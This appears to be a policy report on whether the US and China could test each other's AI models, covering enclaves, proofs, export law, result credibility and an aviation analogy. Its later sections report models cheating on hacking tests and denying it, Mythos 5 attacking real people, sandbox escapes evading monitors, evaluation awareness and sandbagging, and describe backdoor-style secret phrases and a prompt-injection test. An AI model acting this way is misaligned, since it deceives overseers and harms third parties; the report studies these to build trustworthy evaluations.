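A developer can build an interface that lets testers read some of a model's internal calculations, or retrain the model on their own data, while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Charnock and colleagues think this greatly reduces the risk, but testers who collect enough readings may be able to reconstruct parts of the model, and in extreme cases the weights.

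The developer can watch for this more easily if the testers work at its own site. Other industries already use escorts, background checks, reading rooms for sensitive documents and records of every file a visitor opens. Capping the site's outgoing internet traffic would also help. A thief could send out Kimi K3.1 Pro's 3,000 gigabytes of weights in under seven hours over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. With a cap of one megabit per second, which is plenty for scores and notes, it would take about nine months.

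What testers remember is harder to control. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators who work for several companies may unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. The Shanghai AI Laboratory both builds and tests models, so an American developer would probably prefer visitors from a Chinese institute that doesn't build them. A non-disclosure agreement is useful between two American companies because either can sue, but Anthropic could not expect much help from a court if a Chinese state laboratory broke one.

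A sealed facility in a third country would allow the deepest testing. The developer would bring the weights on its own machines, with no outside connection, and guards from both sides would control entry. Testers could retrain the model as a thief might, and the developer would destroy the drives afterwards. But a single theft could not be undone, and developers have been unwilling to take much smaller risks. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) reports no known case of an outside evaluator receiving a readable copy of a frontier model's weights so that it could keep its own test questions private.

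Testing in a sealed room makes more sense for a Chinese model whose developer plans to publish the weights in a month, because a thief would get them only a month early. OpenAI or Anthropic would be risking weights they intend to keep secret for as long as the weights have any value.

### How a secure enclave works

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer where the hardware encrypts everything in memory, so that even the computer's owner should not be able to read it. It could let a Chinese institute test an American model without seeing the weights, while the American company never saw the questions. Trask and colleagues describe a procedure along these lines:

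1. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip. The chip uses them to sign messages, and the manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone check whether a signature came from a genuine chip.
2. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory. The company that owns the computer never has this key.
3. As each piece of software loads, the computer calculates its hash, a short string that changes completely if anyone alters the software. The chip signs the hashes. This signed record is the attestation.
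4. The developer and the testers each compare the hashes with those of the software they agreed to use. Each also supplies a fresh random number for the chip to include, so nobody can pass off an old attestation as a new one.
5. If everything matches, the developer sends in its encrypted weights and the testers send in their encrypted questions.
6. Both sides approve the test program. The enclave runs it, releases only the agreed results, much as an information barrier does in nuclear inspection, and shuts down.

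The attestation identifies which program is running but doesn't show whether the program is safe. A program that sent the weights to the testers could still have a valid attestation, so each side has to read the code or find someone it trusts to read it. That is awkward when the code is a trade secret. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side black out parts of its code, while the software checks that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.

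### What the pilots used and what they cost

The first trial, in 2024, involved no real secrets. Anthropic, the British institute and OpenMined, a non-profit that writes privacy software, tested GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, on five rows of public biology data. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the whole process took 28 minutes, but moving the data and running the test took only 71 seconds. People spent the rest of the time preparing and approving the program. They were all on one call and trusted each other, so American and Chinese lawyers would need much longer.

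Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, used a more capable model, Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion weights. Their enclave ran on ordinary processors and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about twice as much as similar processors without an enclave and 48 times as much as a graphics chip. They had to compress the model to fit it into memory, and the compressed version scored 51.4% on a general-knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed one. A developer could fairly complain that such a test measured a weaker model than the one it sells.

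Newer graphics chips can run enclaves themselves, which removes most of the slowdown. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran a 229-billion-weight model from the Chinese company MiniMax. Turning on the protection slowed the model by about 1.5% on four chips and 3% on eight, though badly chosen settings could slow it by 30–40%. Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, which has an interest in the technology, and they did not test its security.

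In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a trial of double-blind testing, which Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) describe for the company in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. The auditing institute AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with questions that no model had processed before, including some on cyberattacks and on biological and nuclear weapons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested the model separately with its own private questions. Neither institute could see the weights, and Google could not see the questions or answers, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

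Singapore has therefore already done part of a neutral host's job with a closed American model. NIST has its own project with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both sides' secrets.

But Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite is one of Google's lighter models, and it fit on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. Kimi K3.1 Pro would need nearly 40 times as much memory, spread over several linked servers. Asad and Grunseid measured only one server, and Trask and colleagues describe large protected clusters as the next step.

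### Where enclaves can fail

The most serious known weakness is physical access. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, showed that someone who can handle the server can defeat current enclaves with less than $1,000 of equipment. Such an attacker could also forge an attestation that let an unprotected machine pass Nvidia's check. Intel and AMD consider these attacks outside what their enclaves are meant to stop, and expect customers to trust whoever houses the server.

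An enclave therefore would not reliably protect American weights in Beijing or Chinese test questions in an American company's data center. The two sides would still need a guarded room, perhaps in a neutral country, and should accept attestations only from specific chips they know are in that room.

They would also have to trust the chipmakers. Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American, so a Chinese institute may suspect that the US government could force them to help. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on several makers' hardware and letting each party rely on the attestation it prefers. This makes the result more credible but puts the secrets at greater risk, because a flaw in any one enclave could expose them. An American developer would be particularly reluctant to load its weights onto a Chinese chip.

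Google's trial left some gaps that friendly testers could accept but Chinese ones might not. Rewriting all of Gemini's software for outside inspection was too much work, so AVERI agreed that some of it could stay hidden. Google also supplied the cloud computers and the service that checked the attestation, so it had a large part in proving that its own setup was secure.

An enclave can also make distillation harder to notice. Developers detect distillation by reading logs, but they cannot see the questions or answers inside the enclave, while AVERI's staff could read all the answers. So the developer would have to limit how many answers leave the enclave. A hacking test would be even more complicated, because the enclave would have to contain the practice network and the model's tools, and both sides would have to check all that software.

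### How far cryptographic proofs scale

Cryptographic proofs don't require trusting a chipmaker. The developer first publishes a commitment, a kind of fingerprint that ties the developer to one set of weights. It then runs the model on its own machines and attaches to each answer a proof that those weights produced it. If the proof is zero-knowledge, the testers can check it without learning anything else about the weights. The developer still sees the testers' questions, so the proofs protect only the developer's secrets.

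*Beyond Training* (2026), a September review of tools for governing AI models in use, judged that such proofs needed more research before anyone could use them on frontier models. They have improved quickly since. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, proved a 32-billion-weight model's work on 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds on one graphics chip, for 6.4 cents. The proof took more than 40 times as long as running the model, but the price is affordable for a test. Proving all 80,000 exchanges in the invented hacking exercise would cost about $5,100 if each were that long.

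Those proofs would not suit a closed model, because each one leaks a little, and about 20,000 would reveal the weights. Anthropic's FlashProve, which Solberg also describes, hides the weights. It works on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion weights but uses only 16 billion for each token. By default, each proof covers one token of the answer. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) reports that FlashProve's proving time is 71–93 times as long as a normal system takes to read the prompt.

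Both systems also prove the computations of a simplified copy of the model that uses only whole numbers. On ordinary text, Solberg's copy of the 32-billion-weight model chose the same next token as the original 86% of the time. If each choice were independent, the two would agree on ten tokens in a row only about 22% of the time. Different wording does not necessarily make the answers worse, and copies of two newer models scored within 1.7 points of the originals on standard tests. Song wants to prove random samples of the original model's computations instead, but demonstrations so far have covered only models with a few billion weights or parts of larger models.

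### Permission from the United States

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the first general American export controls on model weights, as part of its AI Diffusion Rule. The controls covered closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations and exempted models whose weights were public. They would have made it very hard to send a leading closed model's weights to a Chinese laboratory, but they did not restrict ordinary queries. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was withdrawing the rule.

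The Commerce Department's June 2026 order against Anthropic cut off foreign customers who had never had access to the weights. Lawfare reported that Anthropic restored the models on 1 July, less than three weeks later. But companies had learned that officials could suddenly stop foreigners from using a named model. MacCarthy calls the result a "de-facto licensing regime", in which the government can release a model to everyone, limit it to approved users or ban it, although the framework for testing models before release is officially voluntary. An American company would therefore be unwise to begin a test with Chinese experts without written permission covering the whole test.

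Export law would still apply if the Chinese experts came to California. Under the long-standing rule on "deemed exports", showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States generally counts as exporting it to that person's country. Whether model weights are controlled has been less clear since the 2025 rule was withdrawn. The test material could need a licence even if the model did not. For example, American controls cover unpublished technology for producing certain dangerous pathogens, which could include the answer key to a biology test. Testers from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence would need a licence for nearly any American technology, because the academy is on the Entity List.

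Companies also set their own rules on access. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban on users in China to companies more than half owned by Chinese ones, wherever they operate, so a Chinese developer's subsidiary in Singapore is also excluded. A company can waive its own ban for a test, but it would still need any government licence required.

### Permission from China

Chinese law may restrict the test questions as well as the model. A Chinese team that sends its questions to a model on an American server is sending data abroad, and the Data Security Law of 2021 requires a security review before "important data" leaves the country. Officials could easily decide that questions about weapons or the power grid qualify. China's law on state secrets, revised in 2024, also obliges state bodies to protect some information that is sensitive but not officially secret. A state laboratory would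 probably want approval before showing foreigners its danger thresholds.

The Data Security Law also forbids giving data stored in China to foreign law-enforcement bodies without official approval. CAISI is not a law-enforcement body, but it belongs to the Commerce Department, which enforces American export controls. A Chinese company's lawyers would want a promise that CAISI would not pass the test records to the department's export-control officials.

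China has its own export controls on technology. In 2020 it added several AI technologies to its restricted list, including some for speech recognition and personalised recommendations, so exporting them requires a licence. It is unclear whether the list covers language model weights. Beijing has let companies publish weights, which suggests that it has not applied the list strictly to them. But its intervention over Manus suggests that it might treat an unreleased model differently. If China limits its most capable models to approved users, as MacCarthy expects, American testers would need approval.

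Chinese testers may have less trouble getting their own government's permission to use an American model. MacCarthy writes that China has not approved any American models for use there. However, China's 2023 rules on generative AI cover services offered to the public, so a closed test should fall outside them. American government testers have a similar problem, because the Defense Department and other agencies ban Chinese models from their systems. Such bans evidently allow testing, since CAISI has run Chinese models on its own machines.

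The permissions each side would need depend mostly on the access level. Some of these entries are judgements, since neither country wrote its laws with such a test in mind.

| Access | Chinese testers, American model | American testers, Chinese model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary queries to a released model | Exception to the company's ban; a licence if Washington has restricted the model or the testers | Usually none |
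| Queries without safeguards, or before release | Company's consent and, in practice, clearance from the Commerce Department; Chinese data review for sensitive questions | Company's consent and probably clearance from Beijing |
| Sight of the internals, or the weights | The same, and possibly an export licence, even for work inside the United States | None once the weights are public; before that, probably a data review and possibly a technology-export licence |

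Either government could also change its mind halfway through. If Washington cut off the Chinese team after the American team had finished, China would have exposed its model and received nothing. The two sides could avoid this by testing in short rounds and giving each other access at the same time, so that neither was more than one round ahead.

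## Would either side have reason to believe the results?

A test that finds a dangerous capability is easier to believe than one that finds none. If a model breaks into a practice network, the testers can save its commands and the other side can run them again. If it fails, it may lack the skill, but it is also possible that the developer hid the skill, that the testers did too little to bring it out, or that the model recognised the test and held back.

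### How a developer could hide what a model can do

The simplest trick is to submit a weaker model, such as a version from before the last months of training. Testers who can only send queries can't see the weights, so they would have to detect the substitution from the model's answers. A developer could also train the real model to fail hacking tasks unless the prompt contains a secret phrase, then submit that version. As with the hidden five-word trigger described earlier, testers would almost certainly never guess the phrase, and the developer could use it to restore the skill at any time.

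A developer can inflate a model's benchmark score by training it on the test questions. To game a safety test, the developer would instead train the model to refuse or fail the questions. Suppose a model refuses 98 of 100 harmful requests on a list the developer has seen, but only 70 of 100 similar requests on a new list. The first score is accurate for that list, but it badly underestimates what a criminal could get from the model.

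A developer could also supply the right weights but give testers only a basic version of its agent software, keeping the better version for its own staff. An agent depends on this software to run its commands, store its notes and let it try again. Withholding the better version would be hard to call cheating unless the two sides had agreed beforehand which software to use.

### What the multinational exercises found about settings

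Even honest testers can get a wrong answer. Much of the public evidence on this comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government testing bodies that began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. China is not among its members, which the British AI Security Institute (UK AISI, 2026) lists as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States.

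The network ran joint exercises in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australia's Department of Industry, 2025) describes the second, which tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages, and names no Chinese participant. The third and largest tested agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), the full report, states that every member except the United States took part, though the hacking tests used software that CAISI had written.

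Part of the July exercise, which Singapore led, dealt with fraud and leaks of private information. Two models, a large closed one and a smaller open-weight one, each attempted 156 tasks in English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin and Telugu. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. Others were innocent, but a file the model had to read contained a hidden instruction to send the user's data elsewhere. The closed model behaved safely on 33–57% of tasks, depending on the language, and the open one on 14–35%. Each figure comes from a single run, and a difference of two percentage points is only about three tasks.

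Two other language models judged the agents' behavior, and human annotators checked their verdicts. The better judge disagreed with the humans on 15–36% of tasks and the other on 23–41%. In most languages the judges were more lenient than the humans, but in Mandarin both were stricter. American and Chinese testers who used an automatic judge would therefore need people from both countries to check its verdicts, particularly if the judge was an American or Chinese model.

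The other part of the exercise tested hacking. Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open models on 40 hard tasks from Cybench and 79 easier ones from Intercode. They varied one setting at a time to see how much the results changed. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) confirms the AI Office's role.

| Setting | Change | Effect |
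|---|---|---|
| Temperature, which controls how random the answers are | Values from 0.55 to 1.15 | Model E did worse at high values; Model F changed little |
| Limit on tokens per attempt | Doubled from 2.5 million to 5 million | Almost no extra successes |
| Attempts per task | Up to 10 | Uncertainty fell over the first five, then levelled off |
| Instructions | Extra prompts to reason carefully | No significant effect |
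| Tools | Python or command-line tool removed | No significant effect |

Seah and colleagues had not expected most settings to matter so little. But neither model could solve much of Cybench, and a better prompt or a longer time limit may not help a model that is far from solving a task. UK AISI warns in its summary, *International joint testing exercise*, that a low token limit could hide stronger models' abilities. It also reports that the two models ran into faults in the practice machines on 13–40% of the tasks they failed, so the testers may have been to blame for some of those failures.

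The number of attempts allowed at each task can change a model's score. Model F solved 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks on some attempts and failed them on others. If a model has a 30% chance of solving a task each time, a team that allows one attempt will report about 30% on such tasks, while a team that allows ten and counts any success will report about 97%, because the chance of ten failures in a row is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. An American and a Chinese laboratory could honestly publish these two figures for the same model.

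High scores can also mislead. Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that UK AISI tested five frontier models for cheating on hacking tasks, and all five cheated. Most of them denied it when asked. A model that cheats hasn't shown that it can do the hack being tested, so both teams should check how a model succeeded before counting the success.

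No Chinese institution took part in the July exercise, and the report doesn't name the models, so it is unclear whether any were Chinese. One of the two agents in the fraud tests officially supported English, French and Hindi but not Mandarin, and one of the judges supported only English, so those two are unlikely to be Chinese, but any of the others could be. Hiding the names also makes mistakes harder to resolve. UK AISI's summary says Model F got worse at high temperatures, while the full report says it was Model E, and outsiders can't rerun the test on either model.

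### The February 2026 consensus

The network has since refocused on the science of evaluation, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. CAISI hosted its members and people from industry in San Diego in December 2025 to look for best practices in automated testing. In February 2026, the network announced what it called a consensus, which NIST describes as preliminary. MLex's *Global AI safety institutes share consensus and questions on AI evaluations* (2026) reports that the institutes agreed on principles about a test's objectives, transparency and reproducibility. They left open how to test whole AI systems as well as models, and what information testers should share.

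In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published fuller guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It covers tests that score each answer without direct human judgement, often by using another language model, as Australia's Department of Industry explains in *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026). China was not a member of the network, but Chinese laboratories can still read and follow the guidance.

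Rivals have a harder time than allies deciding what to share. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's ISED, recommends giving readers enough information to understand a result, trust it and use it responsibly. For a hacking test, that information would include some of the prompts and transcripts that the United States and China have good reason to keep from each other.

### When the model notices the test

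If a model can tell it is being tested, its results could mislead both teams even if the developer and the testers are honest. On 2 December 2026, UK AISI published new evidence from its tests of unreleased models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many properties that let people monitor AI agents were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. In one test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that evaluators were reading its reasoning.

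Chinese models do this too. Neo Research, a Singapore laboratory, gave models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai a test developed by Anthropic, in which a fictional situation threatens the model's goals or continued operation. Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that the Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 60%, according to Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored nearly 80%.

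The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they notice a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that adding one line telling Anthropic's Fable 5.2 that it was in a benchmark reduced the share of runs in which it cheated from 34% to 7%. The same line hardly affected the earlier Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment in a single test environment, and peralice calls it tentative.

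Older experiments on OpenAI's reasoning models had similar results. According to *AI safety at the frontier*, a roundup of research from 2025, removing signs of awareness from a model's written reasoning raised the rate of covert rule-breaking from 13.2% to 24.2%. Adding such signs lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%.

A later OpenAI paper, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), found instead that all six models it studied handled warnings and restrictions worse in tests than in similar real work. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for made a large one. Correct and incorrect explanations moved the results in opposite directions. A model that guesses the wrong purpose may therefore look more dangerous than it is.

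Believing that a situation is a test can also make a model behave worse. During a UK AISI hacking test in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) recreated the test and found that the model often decided, for bad reasons, that its targets were simulated. The model also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The paper advises testers not to excuse bad behavior on the grounds that the model thought it was in a simulation.

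So the two governments could not mark every score up or down by a fixed amount. For the newest models, they may not know how large the effect is. Anthropic found in its own audits that awareness of being tested shaped a choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts. But *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the company gives little or no estimate of how the model's behavior changed.

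Testers often look for evaluation awareness by reading a model's written reasoning, but this method is becoming less reliable. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any steps, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model could only solve problems that would take such a student six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving a subject out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. A model might therefore recognise a test without writing anything about it.

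Testers may also miss what an agent does. UK AISI asked models to try to escape from a simulated sandbox, a closed environment for running an agent safely, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts Mythos 5.2 made succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, and UK AISI tested an unreleased version with its safeguards off. Still, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) treats monitoring as a core defence, and a joint test of hacking agents would depend on monitoring.

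Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, is the most worrying possibility for a dangerous-capability evaluation. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026) summarises UK AISI's findings up to January. Models could sometimes underperform when told to, but there was no evidence yet that they did so on their own. A developer's secret instruction was therefore the more immediate danger, though several generations of models have come out since.

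### What 300 clean trials can show

Suppose a model completes 300 trials without once doing what the testers fear. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. With 300 trials, the bound is 3/300, or 1%. If the true rate were above 1%, the testers would have had at least a 95% chance of seeing a failure.

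A bound of 1% is not very reassuring for a model that carries out a million tasks a day, because it allows up to 10,000 failures a day. To rule out a failure rate above one in a million, the testers would need about 3 million trials without a failure. The trials also have to be a fair sample of the model's real work. Running ten tasks 30 times each won't reveal a weakness that appears only on other tasks.

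The rule does not apply when the model can tell that it is being tested, because the trials then measure how often it fails during tests. Suppose a model suspects a test in 96% of trials and always behaves well when it does. Only 12 of the 300 trials would show how it behaves when it suspects nothing. Solving (1 − p)¹² = 0.05 gives an upper bound of about 22% on its failure rate in that condition, instead of 1%. This example assumes more than the evidence shows about Mythos 5.2, which considered the possibility of a test in 96% of runs but did not necessarily believe it or act on it. If the hypothetical model suspected a test every time, even 3 million clean trials would not show how it behaves when it suspects nothing.

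### Checks on the model and the questions

To guard against a switched model, the developer can give both governments a hash, or fingerprint, of the weight files before the test. They can't work out the weights from it. If Moonshot later publishes the weights, anyone can recalculate the hash and check whether it matches. The two sides must agree on the exact files, because even compressing the model would change the hash, and a mismatch wouldn't show whether the change mattered.

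OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models private, so a fingerprint alone would be of little use to Chinese testers. They would also need attestation hardware or a cryptographic proof to show that the copy they are testing has that fingerprint. Even a match would not reveal a secret phrase that unlocks hidden skills, or a stronger model that the company never submitted.

Keeping test questions secret helps prevent developers from training their models on them. Each side writes half the questions and keeps them from the other side's developers. The testers can also mix in published questions of similar difficulty. If a model refuses to answer far more of the published questions than the secret ones, its developer has probably trained it on the published ones. When a closed model runs on its developer's servers, the developer may see the questions the first time they are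 used, so the testers should use each one only once. New questions don't help if the developer has trained the model to fail at hacking in general, or if the model behaves differently whenever something looks like a test.

Repeating the test after release can catch a developer that submitted a weaker model. If the submitted version solved 14 of 40 tasks and the public one solves 24, the developer would need to explain the difference. The same team should run both tests with the same settings, or a difference in method could look like a change in the model. For a closed model, the developer would have to turn off the safeguards again to make the comparison fair, and one repeat isn't enough because the developer can change the model at any time. For an open-weight model, the repeat comes too late to stop the release.

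| Check | What it can catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint of the weights | A different model at release, if the weights are public or hardware can prove which model is running | Hidden skills in the same weights; better tools; a model nobody submitted |
| Secret questions from both sides | Training on known questions | General training to fail; evaluation awareness |
| Repeat test after release | A weaker model submitted for the first test | Models used only inside the company; a model that behaves well in every test |

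None of these checks deals with evaluation awareness. Hsu and Arnesen's approach of comparing a model's behavior in tests and in real work would help, but OpenAI is very unlikely to let a Chinese team read its customers' conversations. Apollo Research (2026), a company that tests models for deception, argues that outside testers need to see a model's internals, because a model can be aware of a test without saying so in its output. With that access, they could try to suppress the awareness and see whether the model's behavior changes. Testers who have the weights can also briefly retrain the model on hacking tasks, which should bring back a hidden skill faster than it would teach a new one. Researchers have only begun to work out which methods are reliable. UK AISI compared ten ways of detecting sandbagging in December 2025.

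American testers already have the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, but Chinese testers don't have Claude's. Washington would therefore have better reason to believe a reassuring result about Kimi than Beijing would about Claude.

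## Could the two countries accept each other's evaluations, as they do for aircraft?

The World Internet Conference report suggests mutual recognition as a later step for AI. Each government would accept the other's findings rather than insist on repeating tests whose results it may already believe. The United States and China already have such an agreement for civil aircraft, but its record is discouraging. They took twelve years to get from the agreement to working procedures, and each can still review the other's work on a new airliner.

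In 2023 the political scientist Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an international organisation, modelled partly on the UN's civil aviation body, that would certify countries' oversight of AI. The aviation agreement between the United States and China is much narrower, and is more useful as a comparison than as a template.

### How the aviation agreement works

The two governments signed the agreement in Washington on 20 October 2005 and put the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the Civil Aviation Administration of China (CAAC) in charge of it. The treaty's five articles, in the FAA's *Agreement Between the Government of the United States of America*, do not require either country to accept any particular approval. The regulators first study each other's systems in six areas, including aircraft design, maintenance and flight simulators. If they agree that their systems in one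 area are "sufficiently equivalent or compatible", they write procedures for accepting each other's findings there. A country can therefore accept the other's work on aircraft without accepting its work on flight schools.

AIN (2017), an aviation news service, reported that the procedures for aircraft followed in October 2017 and allowed each regulator to submit applications to the other for every category of product. The regulators had spent several of the intervening years reviewing each other's certification systems. Some cooperation continued in the meantime under older procedures.

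The aircraft arrangement depends on "mutual confidence and trust" in each regulator's technical competence, according to the FAA's *Implementation Procedures for Airworthiness* (2017). If a Chinese inspector correctly checks a Chinese aircraft against American rules, the finding is as valid as one the FAA made. Each regulator has to know the other's rules and apply them well, but the two countries' rules don't have to be identical.

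Acceptance means one regulator's approval counts in the other country without a second approval. In validation, the importing country's regulator issues its own approval, after anything from a paperwork check to a full technical review.

| Route | What the importing regulator does | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | Nothing | Minor design changes, many replacement parts, repairs |
| Streamlined validation | Checks the paperwork and issues its own approval within 35 working days | Products or changes that raise none of 15 listed safety concerns |
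| Limited technical validation | Reviews the areas of concern | Familiar types of product that raise at least one concern |
| Full technical validation | Reviews whatever it thinks necessary | The first product of its type |

Acceptance mostly covers small matters, and a new airliner always needs validation. The full and limited reviews have no deadline.

Five weeks after announcing the procedures, the FAA was still far from trusting all of China's work. *Areas for Further Technical Confidence Building* (2017) lists most of the rules for large airliners as subjects on which the FAA wanted more experience with Chinese findings. The FAA also planned full reviews of the first Chinese engine, propeller and helicopter. For every kind of product, the list includes any technology that was new to the FAA. The CAAC can get a subject removed by showing that the FAA has found few gaps in its work. The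 FAA can add subjects if it keeps finding gaps, but it also has to provide evidence.

The regulators also audit samples of each other's approvals and tell each other about important changes in their laws, organisation or key staff. Officials working on a project try to settle disputes themselves before involving their superiors. Either regulator can leave on 60 days' notice, but approvals made before then remain valid.

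### What happened to China's airliners

The first big test of the relationship began in 2010, before the procedures existed, when the FAA started a "shadow certification" of the ARJ21, a regional jet with up to 90 seats from the state-owned manufacturer Comac. FAA staff watched the CAAC certify the aircraft under Chinese rules to judge whether the CAAC was competent. FlightGlobal reported beforehand that if the CAAC passed, Comac could apply for an American certificate.

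A CAAC official said in *Jet closer to market-entry clearance* (Wang, 2015) that the FAA checked 53 randomly chosen tests out of the more than 300 in the Chinese programme. That is a reasonable sample, because if ten of 300 tests had been faulty, it would have had about an 86% chance of including at least one of them. But the inspectors would still have had to recognise the fault, and the article appeared in China Daily, a state newspaper.

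The shadow process ended in early 2015 without an American certificate, Reuters reported in *China-made regional jet set for delivery, but no U.S. certification* (Govindasamy and Miller, 2015). The two regulators had argued over technical and bureaucratic issues. People close to Comac suspected that the FAA was moving slowly partly for political and economic reasons. The FAA replied that it had never intended to certify the ARJ21 through this process, and that Comac planned a later version to meet American standards. The jet still had no FAA certificate in March 2024 (Fortune, 2024).

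The 2017 procedures raised hopes for Comac's larger C919, a competitor to the Boeing 737. The FAA said the two countries would move towards automatic approval of each other's designs (South China Morning Post, *US and China forge deal for mutual recognition of aircraft safety approvals*). But Richard Aboulafia, an American industry analyst, thought the deal was more symbolic than concrete. Lin Zhijie, a Chinese analyst, also called it significant "at least symbolically", because it raised Chinese regulation to the global standard (Mo, *China, U.S. Agree on Standards for Aviation Design*).

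Europe's regulator has since become the C919's main route to Western approval. Sources told Chen (2026), in *EU test pilots find ‘no major hardware risks’ with China’s C919 jet*, that the regulator's pilots had nearly finished their test flights by July 2026 and had found "no major hardware risks", but warned that certification was not imminent. Four months later, *Beyond Western Validation* (Wu, 2026) still described Western validation as a process that would take years. The European review is evidence of how slowly a Western regulator comes to trust a new Chinese airliner, but it does not test the American agreement.

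Comac has found customers without Western approval. Wu reports that airlines in Indonesia, Laos and Vietnam have carried more than 700,000 passengers on nine of its regional jets, now called the C909. In August 2026 the C919 made its first scheduled international flight, from Beijing to Mongolia, according to Euronews' *Can China's C919 jet take on Boeing and Airbus?* (2026). An AI developer could similarly ignore an American finding and sell to countries that accept Chinese tests.

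Approvals can also become bargaining chips. NBR's *Delayed Airbus deliveries tied to Comac C919 approval* (2026) reports that Europe's slow review of the C919 is said to be the reason for delays to Airbus deliveries in China. If Beijing is using deliveries to put pressure on Europe, it could apply similar pressure over a disputed AI evaluation.

### Two decisions on the Boeing 737 MAX

Even with the procedures in force, China made its own decisions about the Boeing 737 MAX. On 10 March 2019 a MAX crashed in Ethiopia, less than five months after another had crashed in Indonesia. The CAAC grounded the model the next day. The FAA still considered it safe to fly then, and grounded it on 13 March.

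The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020, once Boeing had changed its software and pilots had new training. The CAAC approved the changes a year later, in December 2021, and Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with the MAX until January 2023. The CAAC had its own technical questions, but relations between the two countries were also bad, and it is hard to know how much each contributed to the delay.

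In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had misled the FAA about the software involved in the 737 MAX crashes. A country that relies on another's certificate also relies on what the manufacturer told the regulator that issued it. China was safer because it could judge the aircraft for itself. Likewise, if CAISI and a Chinese laboratory began accepting each other's AI test results, each would still need a team that could run the tests itself.

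### What each country requires of AI developers

The two aviation regulators began with similar rules because China had adopted much of the American system. Both countries even use the same number, part 25, for their rules on large airliners.

The two countries' AI requirements are much further apart. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* compares 30 Chinese and 14 American documents collected in April 2024, and rates the overlap on each subject as strong, moderate or weak. It rates model evaluations, adversarial testing and outside audits as moderate, meaning the two countries partly agreed but had important differences. Both wanted testing before and after release, as well as standard methods.

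The two countries differed most on what to test for. In American documents, the question was how much a model would add to someone's ability to build a weapon, beyond what they could find on the internet. CAICT, a Chinese state research institute, treated hazardous chemicals as a type of forbidden content, in the same category as gambling and pornography. A model can pass that kind of test by refusing to answer.

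China's Basic Safety Requirements for generative AI services, a 2024 document from the standards committee TC260, also concentrate on content. An early draft mentioned chemical and biological weapons, but a later one dropped them. The requirements do mention that a model could write malware. In one part of the assessment, the developer asks the model at least 1,000 questions from a set covering 31 risks, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. If the questions were spread evenly, a model could fail every question on three of the risks and still pass, which may be tolerable if the failures are rude answers but not if they are help with a pathogen.

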